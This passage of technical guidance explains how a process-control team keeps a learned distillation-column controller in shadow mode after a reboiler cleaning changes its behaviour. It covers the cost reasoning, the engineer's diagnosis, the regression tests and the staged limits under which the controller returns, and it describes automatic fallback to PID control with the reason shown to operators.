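An unexplained fall of 2 points in half an hour is not an emergency. If nothing corrected it, the level would drop from 50% to its soft limit of 45% in 75 minutes, and to the fallback limit of 30% in five hours. The controller might well cope, but its tests all used a dirtier reboiler, and nobody yet knows whether the cleaning is the only thing that changed.

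**The controller therefore runs only in shadow mode for the day, while the PID loop and the operators run the column.** It was already off because operators start up the column themselves. With a steam bill of $1 million a year, losing the 5% saving for a day costs about $137. An unplanned shutdown costs $400,000 in the earlier example, so keeping the controller in shadow mode is worth it if letting it control the column would add even a one-in-2,900 chance of a shutdown.

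In the morning, the process engineer checks that the condensate flow has risen and that nobody recalibrated the feed meter during the same stop. The engineer then refits the simulator's heat-transfer value. If the value returns to roughly where it was after the previous cleaning and the forecast error drops back to about 1 point, the cleaning explains the change. The unchanged controller goes through the regression suite on the refitted simulator that afternoon.

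If the controller passes and the day's shadow log looks normal, it returns the next morning under the limits of the second handover stage, which are 5 points either way for each valve. After three day shifts without an alarm, it gets its full range back. If it fails, the team retrains it, and the new version must pass the longer tests for retrained controllers. If no plausible heat-transfer value fits, the controller stays off while someone looks for a leaking tube or a valve left half closed.

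If the same alarm sounds at two in the morning, with no engineer on site and no cleaning on record, the DCS should still first hand control to the fallback, without the shift having to diagnose anything. The operators' screen should show why the controller is off, who is working on it and what has to happen before it can be turned back on. Otherwise the controller may still be off a month later, for the reason Moreira and colleagues found at Braskem.
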